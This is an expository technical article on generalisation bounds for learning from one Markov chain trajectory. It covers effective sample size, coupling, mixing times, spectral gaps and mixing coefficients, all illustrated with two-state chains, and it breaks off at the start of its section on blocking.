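# Generalisation bounds for learning from a single trajectory of a Markov chain

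## Learning from one trajectory, and what correlation does to an average

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a prediction rule can do on new cases than on the data used to choose it. The limit holds with a stated probability for a stated amount of data. Statistical learning theory, which supplies these theorems, usually assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated throws of the same die.

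Much data does not consist of independent examples. A speech recogniser processes successive slices of one recording, and a tracking system processes successive positions of one object. *Learning from non-irreducible Markov chains* (Sandrić and Šebek, 2021) gives both as examples, along with market prices. Neighbouring observations in such data resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an independent example would. The standard simple model is a Markov chain, with a single run as the training data. The question is then how many independent examples would be as useful as 10,000 consecutive ones. For the two-state chains below, the answer ranges from one to 190,000.

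### Chain, predictor and risk

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states X_1, X_2, X_3, ... in which the distribution of X_{t+1}, given all the earlier states, depends only on X_t. The transition kernel P gives the distribution P(x, ·) of the next state for each present state x. If there are finitely many states, the kernel is a table with one row of probabilities per state. *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory* (Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco, 2026) gives the crudest kind of language model as an example, where the state is the current word and the kernel gives the probabilities of the next word. A model with a context of p words is also a Markov chain if the state is defined as the last p words.

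A distribution π is stationary if X_{t+1} has distribution π whenever X_t does. The trajectory is the observed run X_1, ..., X_n.

Suppose we observe n = 10,000 steps of a chain with two states, 0 and 1, that switches state with probability 0.05 at each step. We call this the sticky chain. Its stationary distribution gives each state probability one half. (If the switching probabilities were unequal, p01 from 0 to 1 and p10 from 1 to 0, state 1 would have stationary probability p01/(p01 + p10).) Each visit to a state lasts 20 steps on average, so the trajectory contains only about 500 switches.

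How long does the present state matter? Let d_k be the probability that the chain is in its original state after k steps, minus the probability that it is in the other one. At the outset d_0 = 1. One more step keeps this difference with probability 0.95 and reverses its sign with probability 0.05, so

d_{k+1} = 0.95 d_k − 0.05 d_k = 0.9 d_k, and therefore d_k = 0.9^k.

Under π this is also the correlation between X_t and X_{t+k}. After ten steps it is still 0.35; after fifty it is 0.005.

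A predictor h is a rule that turns an observation into a guess, and a loss function scores the guess, here between 0 (right) and 1 (as wrong as possible). We write ℓ_h(x) for the loss of h in state x. In Sandrić and Šebek's setup, each state contains both an input and its correct answer, or label. In forecasting, each example is a pair (X_t, X_{t+1}), with the present state as the input and the next state as the label. The sequence of pairs is also a Markov chain, so the same theory applies.

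Two averages of the loss matter. The empirical risk is the average along the trajectory, which anyone can compute:

R̂(h) = (1/n) [ℓ_h(X_1) + ... + ℓ_h(X_n)].

The risk is the expected loss in a state with distribution π, which nobody can compute without knowing π:

R(h) = E[ℓ_h(X)], with X distributed as π.

Empirical risk minimisation chooses, from a class of predictors, the one with the lowest empirical risk. Sandrić and Šebek allow any predictor whose empirical risk is within a small margin of the infimum over the class, which covers infinite classes with no exact minimiser.

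### Risk under π, or on a fresh trajectory

With independent examples, every case has the same distribution, so it is clear which distribution new cases should come from. In a trajectory, the distribution may change slightly from X_1 to X_2 and at each later step. Kachaiev and colleagues justify the choice of π by the ergodic theorem. If a chain approaches π from every starting state, the average of a function along almost every trajectory converges to its average under π. The only possible long-run limit of the empirical risk is therefore the risk under π, wherever the trajectory began. They add that assuming the chain starts in π is often unrealistic, because the person collecting the data rarely knows π or is able to sample from it.

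The main alternative is to test the predictor on a fresh trajectory of the same finite length. *Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni, 2022) measures error at a uniformly random time point of a second, independent run of the same system. If the process starts in π, the two risks are equal. Otherwise, the fresh-trajectory risk includes error from the early part of the run, before the chain's distribution is close to π.

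Started in state 0, the sticky chain spends on average a fraction 0.4995 of its first 10,000 steps in state 1, against 0.5 under π. This difference is too small to matter in any application. Over the first 20 steps, however, the fraction is only 0.28. The fresh-trajectory risk is therefore the better measure for a machine that is restarted from the same position every morning and run briefly, while R(h), the risk under π, is better for a system that runs without interruption. The fresh-trajectory risk also has a technical advantage. For any predictor fixed in advance, it is exactly the expected value of the empirical risk, so its difference from R(h) is the bias of the empirical risk as an estimate of R(h).

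Neither notion answers a question that forecasters often have, namely how the predictor will do on the very next step, given where the system is now. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, works this out for an environment that alternates between a calm regime 0 and a crisis regime 1. If crises make up a fraction w of the training distribution and the present regime is calm, then

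next-step risk − training risk = (p01 − w) (R_1(h) − R_0(h)),

where R_0 and R_1 are the risks of h within each regime. Suppose a predictor for the sticky chain is always right in state 0 and always wrong in state 1. Its risk under π is 0.5. From state 0 its next-step risk is 0.05, and from state 1 it is 0.95. More data will not close that gap of 0.45, because the two numbers measure different things. A bound on risk under π is a statement about the long run.

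### The argument for independent data

Suppose for now that X_1, ..., X_n are independent draws from π, and that the class contains a finite number M of predictors. Textbooks prove a guarantee in three steps, and the full argument is in Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

The opening step concerns a single predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its losses are n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(h), and the empirical risk is their average. Variances of independent variables add, so this average has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single loss. Chebyshev's inequality turns that into a probability: a gap of ε or more between R̂(h) and R(h) has probability at most σ²/(nε²). Hoeffding's inequality is much stronger:

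P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To prove the bound, let S be the sum of the n deviations ℓ_h(X_t) − R(h), and let λ > 0. S reaches nε exactly when exp(λS) reaches exp(λnε), and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most E[exp(λS)] / exp(λnε). Since exp(λS) is a product of one exponential per deviation, its expectation is the product of their expectations if the deviations are independent. Each of these expectations, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of a deviation. Hoeffding's lemma bounds it by exp(λ²/8), because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which equals exp(−2nε²) when λ = 4ε. Applying the same argument to −S and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

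The next step covers the whole class. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds for any events whatever, dependent or not. So the probability that some predictor in the class has a gap of ε or more is at most 2M exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

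|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε, where ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.014 for one predictor and 0.023 for a thousand. The margin depends on the number of predictors only through its logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets this logarithm as the length of the description needed to identify the selected predictor.

The bound has to cover the whole class, even though only the minimiser is used, because the minimiser depends on the data and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to predictors that do not. In an example from Seldin, someone wants to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample contains n of them, and the class contains every possible assignment of even and odd. The minimiser makes no mistakes on the sample, but it can only guess for the students it has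 not seen, who are at least half of the total, so its risk is at least a quarter.

Once the margin ε holds for every member of the class, the conclusion for the minimiser is plain arithmetic. Let ĥ be the minimiser and g the predictor with the lowest risk in the class. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(g) + ε ≤ R(g) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk, and the outer two follow from the margin. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David restate this as a sample size, with 2 ln(2M/δ)/ε² examples sufficing to come within ε of the best risk in the class. For M = 1,000 predictors, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, that is 8,478 examples.

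### Where a trajectory breaks it

When the data come from a trajectory, only the part of the proof that deals with a single predictor has to change. The union bound and the final arithmetic stay the same.

The mildest problem is that the losses may not be identically distributed. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to independent losses with different means, and their average concentrates around the average of those means. Identical distribution matters only for showing that this average of means equals R(h). For a trajectory whose initial distribution is not π, the average of means is the fresh-trajectory risk, which differs from R(h) by at most 0.0005 for the sticky chain started in state 0.

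Without independence, the Chebyshev argument fails as it stands, because the variance of a sum of correlated losses is not the sum of their variances. The moment generating function of the sum does not factor either. At that step of the proof, Seldin warns that the problem is not only with the technique, since the average of some dependent variables never approaches its mean.

The union bound over predictors does not work for infinite classes, and the standard proofs for these classes also use independence in another way. They bound how much the largest gap over the class can change when one of the n examples is replaced. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the other examples stay fixed, the change is at most 1/n. On a trajectory, the other examples do not stay fixed, because later states depend on earlier ones. Changing the state of the sticky chain at time t from 0 to 1 raises the probability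 of finding it in state 1 at time t + k by 0.9^k. The sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... is 10, so this single change raises the expected number of visits to state 1 by ten. Ziemann and colleagues report that symmetrisation, which swaps training examples for fresh independent copies, also does not work on temporally correlated data, and they use an information-theoretic approach instead.

### The variance of a correlated average

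The variance is the easiest of these to repair, because one can simply calculate it. Let f be any function of the state, such as the loss of a fixed predictor, and suppose the chain starts in π. Write σ² for the variance of f(X_t) and ρ_k for the correlation between f(X_t) and f(X_{t+k}), which depends only on the lag k. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of times, divided by n². There are n pairs of a time with itself, each contributing σ². There are n − k pairs at lag k, each contributing σ²ρ_k and each counted twice. Hence

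Var(average) = (σ²/n) [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ_k], with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1.

For independent data the bracket equals 1. When the correlations die out long before lag n, the factor 1 − k/n hardly matters, and the bracket is close to τ = 1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + ...). The variance-based effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + ...)).

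*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls the denominator the autocorrelation time, the number of correlated steps equivalent to one independent draw. Most of this vocabulary comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods in which statisticians run a chain to compute averages under its stationary distribution. The phrase itself is older. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) traces one use to work on climate records in the 1970s.

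For the sticky chain, ρ_k = 0.9^k for every non-constant function of the state, since with two states any such function is a rescaled copy of the state itself. The correlations add up to 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the denominator is 19, and

n_eff = 10,000 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 526.

Keeping the factor 1 − k/n changes the 19 to 18.98. For a predictor with an error rate near one half, such as the one that errs only in state 1, a single loss has a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 10,000 independent examples, the standard error of the measured error rate would be 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. On the trajectory, it is 0.5/√526, or about 0.022.

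An analyst who ignores the correlation will report a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.01. Under the normal approximation, that interval contains the true risk only about 35 per cent of the time.

If a symmetric two-state chain switches with probability p, the formula simplifies to n_eff = np/(1 − p). For small p this is roughly the expected number of switches. The sticky chain's trajectory consists of about 500 visits to one state or the other, and the steps within a visit repeat the same state. Joulin and Ollivier (2010), in *Curvature, Concentration and Error Estimates for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, offer a rule of thumb for a much wider family of chains. If correlations shrink by a factor 1 − κ at each step, they disappear after roughly 1/κ steps, and n steps are worth about κn independent samples. For the sticky chain κ = 0.1, which gives 1,000, about twice the exact value.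 Their more careful calculation bounds the inflation of the variance by 2/κ = 20, close to the exact 19.

Joulin and Ollivier also separate this loss from the effect of the starting point. The mean squared error of a trajectory average is its squared bias plus its variance. The bias comes from starting away from π and shrinks exponentially with the length of the burn-in, the discarded early part of the run, but some variance remains however long the burn-in is. For the sticky chain started in state 0, the bias of 0.0005 is more than forty times smaller than the standard error, so discarding early steps would barely reduce the error.

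### Two hard cases

The effective sample size can exceed n when some correlations are negative. If the two-state chain switches with probability 0.95 instead of 0.05, the correlation at lag k becomes (−0.9)^k, which is negative at odd lags and positive at even ones. These correlations add up to −0.9/1.9 ≈ −0.474, so the denominator of n_eff is 1/19, and n = 10,000 steps give n_eff = 190,000. The share of those steps spent in state 1 has a standard error of 0.0011, the same as it would have with 190,000 independent draws from π.

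The chain switches state at nearly every step, so deviations from an even split between 0 and 1 cancel almost as soon as they arise. Independent draws have no such tendency and produce lopsided samples by chance. Practitioners of Markov chain Monte Carlo know this effect well. Vehtari and colleagues note that the algorithms in Stan, a widely used statistics package, often produce effective sample sizes larger than the number of draws for some quantities.

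At the other extreme, the chain never switches. Every correlation is then 1, and dropping the factor 1 − k/n is no longer a good approximation. With the factor kept, the bracket equals exactly n, so n_eff = 1 if the starting state was drawn at random from the even split. This is correct, because the trajectory is one random draw followed by 9,999 copies of it, and it contains no information about losses in the other state. Every division of probability between the two states is also stationary now, so π is no longer unique and the ergodic theorem does not give a single limit.

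The problem remains even if the chain can switch states, with probability 0.00001 at each step. The even split is then the unique stationary distribution and the ergodic theorem holds, but about 90 per cent of trajectories of length 10,000 never leave their first state. Such a trajectory looks stable, and an analyst who estimates the variance from it will get zero. Vehtari and colleagues warn that an effective sample size computed from a single run can be a drastic overestimate when the distribution has well-separated regions. Their remedy, which is unavailable to a learner with one trajectory, is to run several chains from scattered starting points and compare them. Their estimate then falls to about the number of separate regions found.

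### One trajectory, many effective sample sizes

n_eff depends on both the chain and the function being averaged. The dependence on the function doesn't appear in the two-state example because all functions of a single state there are rescalings of one another, which is not true of functions of two consecutive states.

A trajectory's effective sample size depends on which predictor is being evaluated. There are four deterministic predictors of the next state from the present one: always 0, always 1, the same as now, and the opposite of now. "Always 0" is wrong whenever the next state is 1, so its losses are correlated in the same way as the states, and on the sticky chain n_eff is 526. "The same as now" is wrong exactly when the chain switches. Switches occur independently from step to step, so these losses are independent and n_eff is the full 10,000 (strictly 9,999, the number of pairs).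 This predictor has risk 0.05, and its measured error rate has a standard error of 0.002.

| Switching probability | Correlation of states at lag k | n_eff, "always 0" | Standard error, "always 0" | n_eff, "same as now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined (loss never varies) |
| 0.05 | 0.9^k | 526 | 0.022 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | (−0.9)^k | 190,000 | 0.0011 | 10,000 |

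The last row shows that the fast-switching chain's surplus applies only to predictors whose loss depends on a single state. For a guarantee that also covers "the same as now", the effective sample size is at most 10,000. Vehtari and colleagues find in simulation that a chain that is super-efficient for the mean of a quantity is unlikely to be super-efficient for its variance or extreme quantiles too. They also caution that the term "effective sample size" can mislead people into treating the correlated sample as interchangeable with an independent one of size n_eff, when the equivalence holds only for a particular average. Poudel defines the effective sample size in a learning bound using the absolute value of the chain's one-step correlation, so chains with switching probabilities 0.05 and 0.95 get the same figure.

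An obvious response is to take the worst case. *A comparison of Bayesian sampling algorithms for high-dimensional particle physics and cosmology* (2024) does this for simulations with many parameters, using the smallest n_eff among them as a conservative overall figure. For a learning bound that is a reasonable start, but it is not enough, because n_eff is a statement about variance and a variance yields only Chebyshev's inequality. Suppose every predictor in a class of M has an effective sample size of at least 526. A loss between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound together give

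P(some predictor has a gap of ε or more) ≤ M / (4 × 526 × ε²).

Getting this below 0.05 requires ε of about 0.10 for a single predictor and 0.19 for the four forecasters. With 106 or more predictors, the margin exceeds 1 and the guarantee is empty. Hoeffding's inequality with 526 independent examples would give a margin of 0.10 for a thousand predictors. Its margin depends on ln M rather than M, where M is the number of predictors, and only an exponential inequality gives this logarithmic dependence. The variance calculation does not justify replacing n with 526 in Hoeffding's formula.

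A learner needs to control the largest gap over the class. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) studies this gap directly and concludes that empirical risk minimisation on dependent data can reach an accuracy comparable to the independent case. For a trajectory, such a result requires a substitute for the line in Hoeffding's proof that splits the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. That substitute requires a measure of dependence for the whole chain, rather than the correlations of one chosen loss function. One such measure is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain is close to π from every starting state.

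## Coupling and mixing in total variation distance

The mixing time compares two distributions: that of the state after k steps from a given start, and π. The usual measure of the gap between them is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions p and q on finitely many states, the event with the largest difference consists of the states where p exceeds q, so

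TV(p, q) = Σ max(p(x) − q(x), 0) = 1 − Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

The last sum is the overlap of the two distributions. From state 0, the sticky chain's next state is 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and from state 1 the probabilities are reversed. The overlap is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so the distance is 0.9.

The formula is easy to use for two states and one step. With many states and steps, writing down all the probabilities becomes impractical, but coupling gives a bound without them.

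### The coupling inequality

A coupling of p and q is a pair of jointly distributed random variables (X, Y) in which X has distribution p and Y has distribution q. X and Y can depend on each other in any way that preserves these distributions. For the sticky chain's two next-state distributions, independent draws of X and Y differ with probability 0.905. Setting Y = 1 − X is also a coupling, in which X and Y always differ.

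The coupling inequality holds for every such choice:

TV(p, q) ≤ P(X ≠ Y).

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Coupling/Minorization/Drift Approach to Markov Chain Convergence Rates*, give a short proof of the coupling inequality. For any event A, outcomes with X = Y contribute equally to P(X in A) and P(Y in A), so they cancel when one probability is subtracted from the other. The remaining part of each probability lies between 0 and P(X ≠ Y), so the difference is at most P(X ≠ Y) in absolute value.

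Some coupling always achieves equality. To construct it, toss a coin that shows heads with probability equal to the overlap. On heads, draw one state from the distribution proportional to min(p, q) and use it for both X and Y. On tails, draw X from the part of p that exceeds q, and Y from the part of q that exceeds p, each rescaled to total 1. These two parts have no state in common, so X and Y differ exactly when the coin shows tails, which has probability TV(p, q). Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, calls this a maximal coupling. For the sticky chain, it makes the two next states agree with probability 0.1 and differ with probability 0.9, so they agree slightly more often than independent draws would.

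### Two copies that merge

To apply this to a chain, we run two copies of it, one from a fixed state and one from π. The second copy has distribution π at every step, so the distance between π and the distribution of the first copy after n steps is at most the probability that the copies differ at step n. If the copies move together once they have met, this is the probability that they have not met by step n.

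Doeblin's condition guarantees a fixed chance of meeting. It requires a number ε > 0, a distribution ν and a number of steps n_0 such that, for every state x,

P^{n_0}(x, ·) ≥ ε ν(·),

where P^{n_0} is the kernel for n_0 steps at once. In other words, all starting states have a share ε of their n_0-step distribution in common. Take n_0 = 1. As long as the copies differ, toss a coin with probability ε of heads. On heads, draw one state from ν and move both copies there. On tails, move each copy separately, using what is left of its own row, (P(x, ·) − εν)/(1 − ε). Each copy taken alone still follows P, because the two cases average to P(x, ·). The copies remain apart after n steps with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, or (1 − ε)^⌊n/n_0⌋ in general, where the brackets mean rounding down. The influence of the starting state therefore shrinks geometrically.

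For the sticky chain, ε = 0.1 and ν is the even split. The rest of each row puts all its probability on the current state. The sticky chain is therefore the same as a chain that, at each step, redraws its state by a fair coin toss with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. Since half the redraws return the current state, the total probability of staying is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. A trajectory of 10,000 steps contains about 1,000 redraws, which matches Joulin and Ollivier's rule of thumb. The variance-based n_eff is only 526 because the intervals between redraws vary in length, and a long interval gives a single draw a large weight in the average.

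The copy started from state 0 and the copy started from π initially differ with probability 0.5 and merge at the first redraw, so they still differ after n steps with probability 0.5 × 0.9^n. This equals the chain's total variation distance from π after n steps when started from state 0, so no other coupling can give a smaller probability.

### The Dobrushin coefficient

Doeblin's condition asks for one share common to all the rows of the kernel, but the argument only ever compares two copies. The Dobrushin coefficient θ uses pairs. It is the largest total variation distance between P(x, ·) and P(y, ·) over all x and y, so any two rows overlap by at least 1 − θ. For all distributions μ and ν,

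TV(μP, νP) ≤ θ TV(μ, ν),

where μP is the distribution one step after μ. Kontorovich and Raginsky (2016), in *Concentration of Measure without Independence*, trace this inequality to Markov himself. It follows from a maximal coupling of μ and ν. The two states differ with probability TV(μ, ν). If they agree, move them together; if they differ, couple the next states as well as possible, and they differ again with probability at most θ. After n steps the factor is θ^n. The sticky chain has θ = 0.9.

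Many chains that mix quickly have θ = 1. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a walker on a 3 × 3 grid either stays put or moves to a horizontally or vertically adjacent cell, with all options equally likely. Walkers in opposite corners have no possible next cell in common, so θ = 1 and the inequality does not establish convergence. After two steps, the distributions from any two starting cells overlap by at least 1/3, although the share common to all nine is only 9/80. The bound from the common share guarantees that the walker's distribution is within 0.01 of π after 78 steps, and the bound from pairs guarantees this after 24. A direct calculation shows that a walker starting in a corner takes 12 steps.

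The same is true of large sparse graphs. Two distant vertices have no neighbours in common, so the coefficient starts at 1 and stays there until walks from the most distant pair can reach a common vertex. We can therefore infer little from θ = 1 for a single step about how the chain behaves over longer periods.

### Mixing time

Let d(k) be the largest distance between P^k(x, ·) and π over all starting states x. The mixing time t_mix is the smallest k with d(k) ≤ 1/4. For the sticky chain, d(k) = 0.5 × 0.9^k, which is 0.266 after six steps and 0.239 after seven, so t_mix = 7. For the walker on the grid, the same calculation gives t_mix = 4.

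The threshold 1/4 is a convention, but it has to be below 1/2. After t_mix steps, the chain's distribution is within 1/4 of π from every start, so the distributions from any two starts are within 1/2 of each other. The t_mix-step kernel therefore has a Dobrushin coefficient of at most 1/2. Each further t_mix steps at least halve the distance between the two distributions, and d(j t_mix) ≤ 2^(−j). For the sticky chain, this bound guarantees a distance to π below 0.01 after 49 steps, while the chain actually needs 38.

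The halving argument also shows that a finite mixing time implies a bound of the form

d(k) ≤ C ρ^k, with ρ < 1 and the same C for every start.

This property is called uniform geometric ergodicity, and Kachaiev and colleagues assume it for their learning guarantees. Paulin notes that it is equivalent to a finite mixing time. A chain with finitely many states has this property if it can get from any state to any other and does not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order.

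This condition is stronger when there are infinitely many states. Kachaiev and colleagues give the example of a chain whose next state is b(X_t) plus normal noise, with b bounded. In one dimension, suppose b ranges from −a to a standard deviations of the noise. The two most distant rows are then normal distributions with means 2a standard deviations apart, and they overlap by 0.32 if a = 1 but by only 0.0027 if a = 3. For a = 3, the guarantee based on θ reaches 1/4 only after more than 500 steps.

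If the drift is unbounded, as in X_{t+1} = 0.5 X_t + noise, the mixing time is infinite. The chain converges geometrically from any given start, but the time this takes grows without limit as the start moves further out, so no single constant C works for every start. Other chains never converge in total variation from any start but still contract in Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart two states are.

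### A trajectory that does not start in π

Coupling also bounds the bias from starting a chain outside its stationary distribution π. Suppose the sticky chain starts in state 0 and a second copy, started from π, uses the same redraws. The two trajectories are identical once they merge, so for any loss between 0 and 1 their empirical risks differ by at most the number of steps before the merger, divided by n. The expected number of such steps is 0.5 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 5. The expected difference is therefore at most 5/10,000 = 0.0005, which equals the bias calculated earlier for the predictor that errs only in state 1. For any chain with a finite mixing time, the halving argument bounds the bias by 2 t_mix/n, which is 0.0014 here.

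A high-probability guarantee proved for a chain started in π also extends to a chain started from a fixed state. Its failure probability δ is an average over starting states, weighted by π, so the failure probability from a particular state x is at most δ/π(x). For the sticky chain, this turns 0.05 into 0.10. If π(x) is very small, this bound is useless, and a burn-in is better. After m discarded steps, the state's distribution is within d(m) of π, so the failure probability on the remaining data is at most δ + d(m). For the sticky chain, m = 50 adds only 0.0026.

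### Spectral gaps, and averages that converge without mixing

The mixing time describes how quickly the distribution of a single state converges to the stationary distribution. *Singular-value gap of nonreversible Markov processes* (2026) treats this speed separately from the speed at which averages converge. The eigenvalues of the kernel explain why the two speeds differ for many chains.

The simplest case is a reversible chain, where π(x)P(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x) for all x and y, so that under π, moves from x to y are as common as moves from y to x. Every chain in the table below is reversible. On a finite state space, the kernel of a reversible chain has real eigenvalues in [−1, 1], the largest of which is 1. If f is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, the correlation of f(X_t) with f(X_{t+k}) is λ^k.

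The spectral gap γ is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue. The absolute spectral gap γ* is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than the top one, which is 1. An eigenvalue near −1 makes γ* small but does not affect γ. In a symmetric two-state chain with switching probability p, the only eigenvalue besides 1 is 1 − 2p.

| Switching probability | θ | t_mix | γ | γ* | Pseudo-spectral gap | Variance-based n_eff, "always 0" |
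|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 7 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 190,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 2 | 0 | 0 | unlimited (variance is zero) |

The chains with switching probabilities 0.05 and 0.95 have the same θ, t_mix and γ*, but their effective sample sizes for "always 0" differ by a factor of 361. A bound that depends on the chain only through its mixing time must be the same for both chains.

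The chain in the last row switches state at every step. If it starts in state 0, it is in state 0 at even times and state 1 at odd times, so its distance from π stays at 1/2. Yet over any even number of steps it spends half its time in each state. Paulin uses this chain to show that γ controls only averages of one fixed function. If the chain starts from π, and we score the states +1 and −1 and swap the scores at every step, the total over n steps is n or −n, each with probability 1/2. A bound for sums in which the function changes with time needs γ*.

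The absolute gap also controls the distribution of the state. Chatterjee (2023), in *Spectral gap of nonreversible Markov chains*, quotes the standard bounds for reversible chains. With π_min the smallest stationary probability of any state, and a threshold of 1/4,

(1/γ* − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ*) ln(4/π_min).

For the sticky chain, these bounds are 6.2 and 20.8, and the true value is 7. The upper bound can be far too large in a chain with very rare states.

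Without reversibility, eigenvalues may be complex and these bounds no longer apply. Paulin instead uses the pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps. Let P* be the kernel of the stationary chain run backwards in time. Combining k steps of P with k steps of P* gives a reversible kernel, which has an ordinary spectral gap, and γ_ps is the largest value of that gap divided by k, over all k. It is at least 1/(2 t_mix), and on a finite state space t_mix is at most (1 + 2 ln 2 + ln(1/π_min))/γ_ps. It serves as the constant in inequalities for averages along non-reversible chains. However, because it is tied to the mixing time, it is zero for a periodic chain, even though the chain's averages may converge very well.

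Chatterjee defines a gap that describes only how fast the averages converge. It is the second-smallest singular value of I − P, where I is the identity matrix, and it equals γ for reversible chains. Let τ be the reciprocal of this gap, and start the chain in π. The average of any function with variance 1 then has a standard error of at most √(4τ/n). Conversely, if n is below τ/3, the average of some such function has a standard error of at least 1/132.

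His examples include a ring of N positions on which the state moves one place to the right at every step. This chain never mixes, but τ is of order N because each full turn visits every position once. If the state instead moves with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays, the chain mixes in time of order N², while τ is still of order N. Measuring the amount of data by the number of mixing times in such a trajectory would badly underestimate how useful it is for estimating averages.

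### β- and φ-mixing

Mixing coefficients describe dependence in any random sequence, Markov or not, by comparing its whole past with its future from k steps ahead onwards. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, sets out eight, and two matter most here. φ(k) is the largest value of |P(B | A) − P(B)|, where A is a past event with positive probability and B is an event in that future. β(k) is the average total variation distance between the distribution of that future given the past and its unconditional distribution. Since β averages over pasts and φ uses the worst case, β(k) ≤ φ(k). A sequence is β-mixing or φ-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to zero as k grows.

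For a stationary Markov chain both become simple. The past up to time t affects the future only through X_t. Two copies of the chain that agree at time t + k can stay together from then on, so their entire futures are no further apart than their states at that time. Since X_t has distribution π, averaging over it gives

β(k) = Σ π(x) TV(P^k(x, ·), π).

So β(k) is the average distance of the k-step distribution from π, with starting states weighted by π. Replacing the average with a maximum over starting states of positive probability under π gives φ(k). This equals d(k) for a finite chain in which every state has positive probability under π. In the sticky chain, the k-step distributions from the two starting states are equally far from π, so β(k) = φ(k) = 0.5 × 0.9^k.

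When the switching probabilities are unequal, φ and β differ. Suppose the chain moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.001 and back with probability 0.099. State 1 then has stationary probability 0.01, and correlations are still multiplied by 0.9 at each step. The two-state formulas in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (Wolfer and Alquier, 2024) give φ(k) = 0.99 × 0.9^k and β(k) = 0.0198 × 0.9^k. The worst-case mixing time is 14 steps, but β(k) is below 1/4 even at k = 0. The paper proves that the ratio of the worst-case to the average mixing time can be arbitrarily large, even with two states.

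Wolfer and Alquier recommend the average mixing time as less pessimistic, but caution that the halving argument does not carry over to β. The example shows why, since β starts low because state 1 is rare and then falls no faster than φ. On larger chains, the average mixing time can be a real improvement. They cite a result for walks on the largest connected part of a sparse random graph with N vertices, where mixing takes order log N steps from a random vertex and order (log N)² from the worst one.

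For the chain X_{t+1} = 0.5 X_t + noise, φ(k) is 1 at every lag k, because some starts are too far out for the chain to mix within k steps. Such starts are very rare under π, so β(k) still shrinks geometrically. *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) cites a theorem that covers a broad class of such linear time-series models. Bradley's survey states that, for stationary chains, β(k) shrinks geometrically if and only if the chain converges geometrically from almost every start, with a constant that may depend on the start. Periodicity prevents even β-mixing. If a chain visits p groups of states in a fixed order, β(k) cannot fall below 1 − 1/p, which is 1/2 for the chain that always switches.

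Wolfer and Alquier describe two observations about t_mix steps apart as approximately independent. This approximation is loose for the sticky chain, where t_mix is seven and states seven steps apart have a correlation of 0.48. β(k) doesn't fall below 0.001 until the gap reaches 59 steps, and a trajectory of 10,000 steps contains only 170 states at that spacing. Learning bounds based on β avoid discarding the other states by grouping the steps into blocks and using β(k) to bound the error from treating separated blocks as independent.

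## Cutting the trajectory into nearly independent blocks

The idea of cutting a dependent sequence into blocks goes back to Bernstein in the 1920s. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, used it to extend uniform convergence from independent data to β-mixing sequences. Uniform convergence means that empirical averages approach their expectations for a whole class of functions at once. More recently, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) used blocking to evaluate one decision rule from data generated by another.

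We split the trajectory into 2m consecutive blocks of a steps each, numbered from 1 to 2m, so that n = 2ma. Neighbouring odd blocks are separated by an even block, so if a is large enough, the odd blocks are nearly independent of each other. The same holds for the even blocks. States within a block are as dependent as before, but the proof allows this because it treats each block as one observation.

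### Replacing blocks with independent copies

Berbee's lemma makes "nearly independent" precise. If V is the past and W is a later block, the lemma gives a block W* that has the same distribution as W, is independent of V, and differs from W with probability exactly β. Here β is the total variation distance between the distribution of W given V and the unconditional distribution of W, averaged over V.

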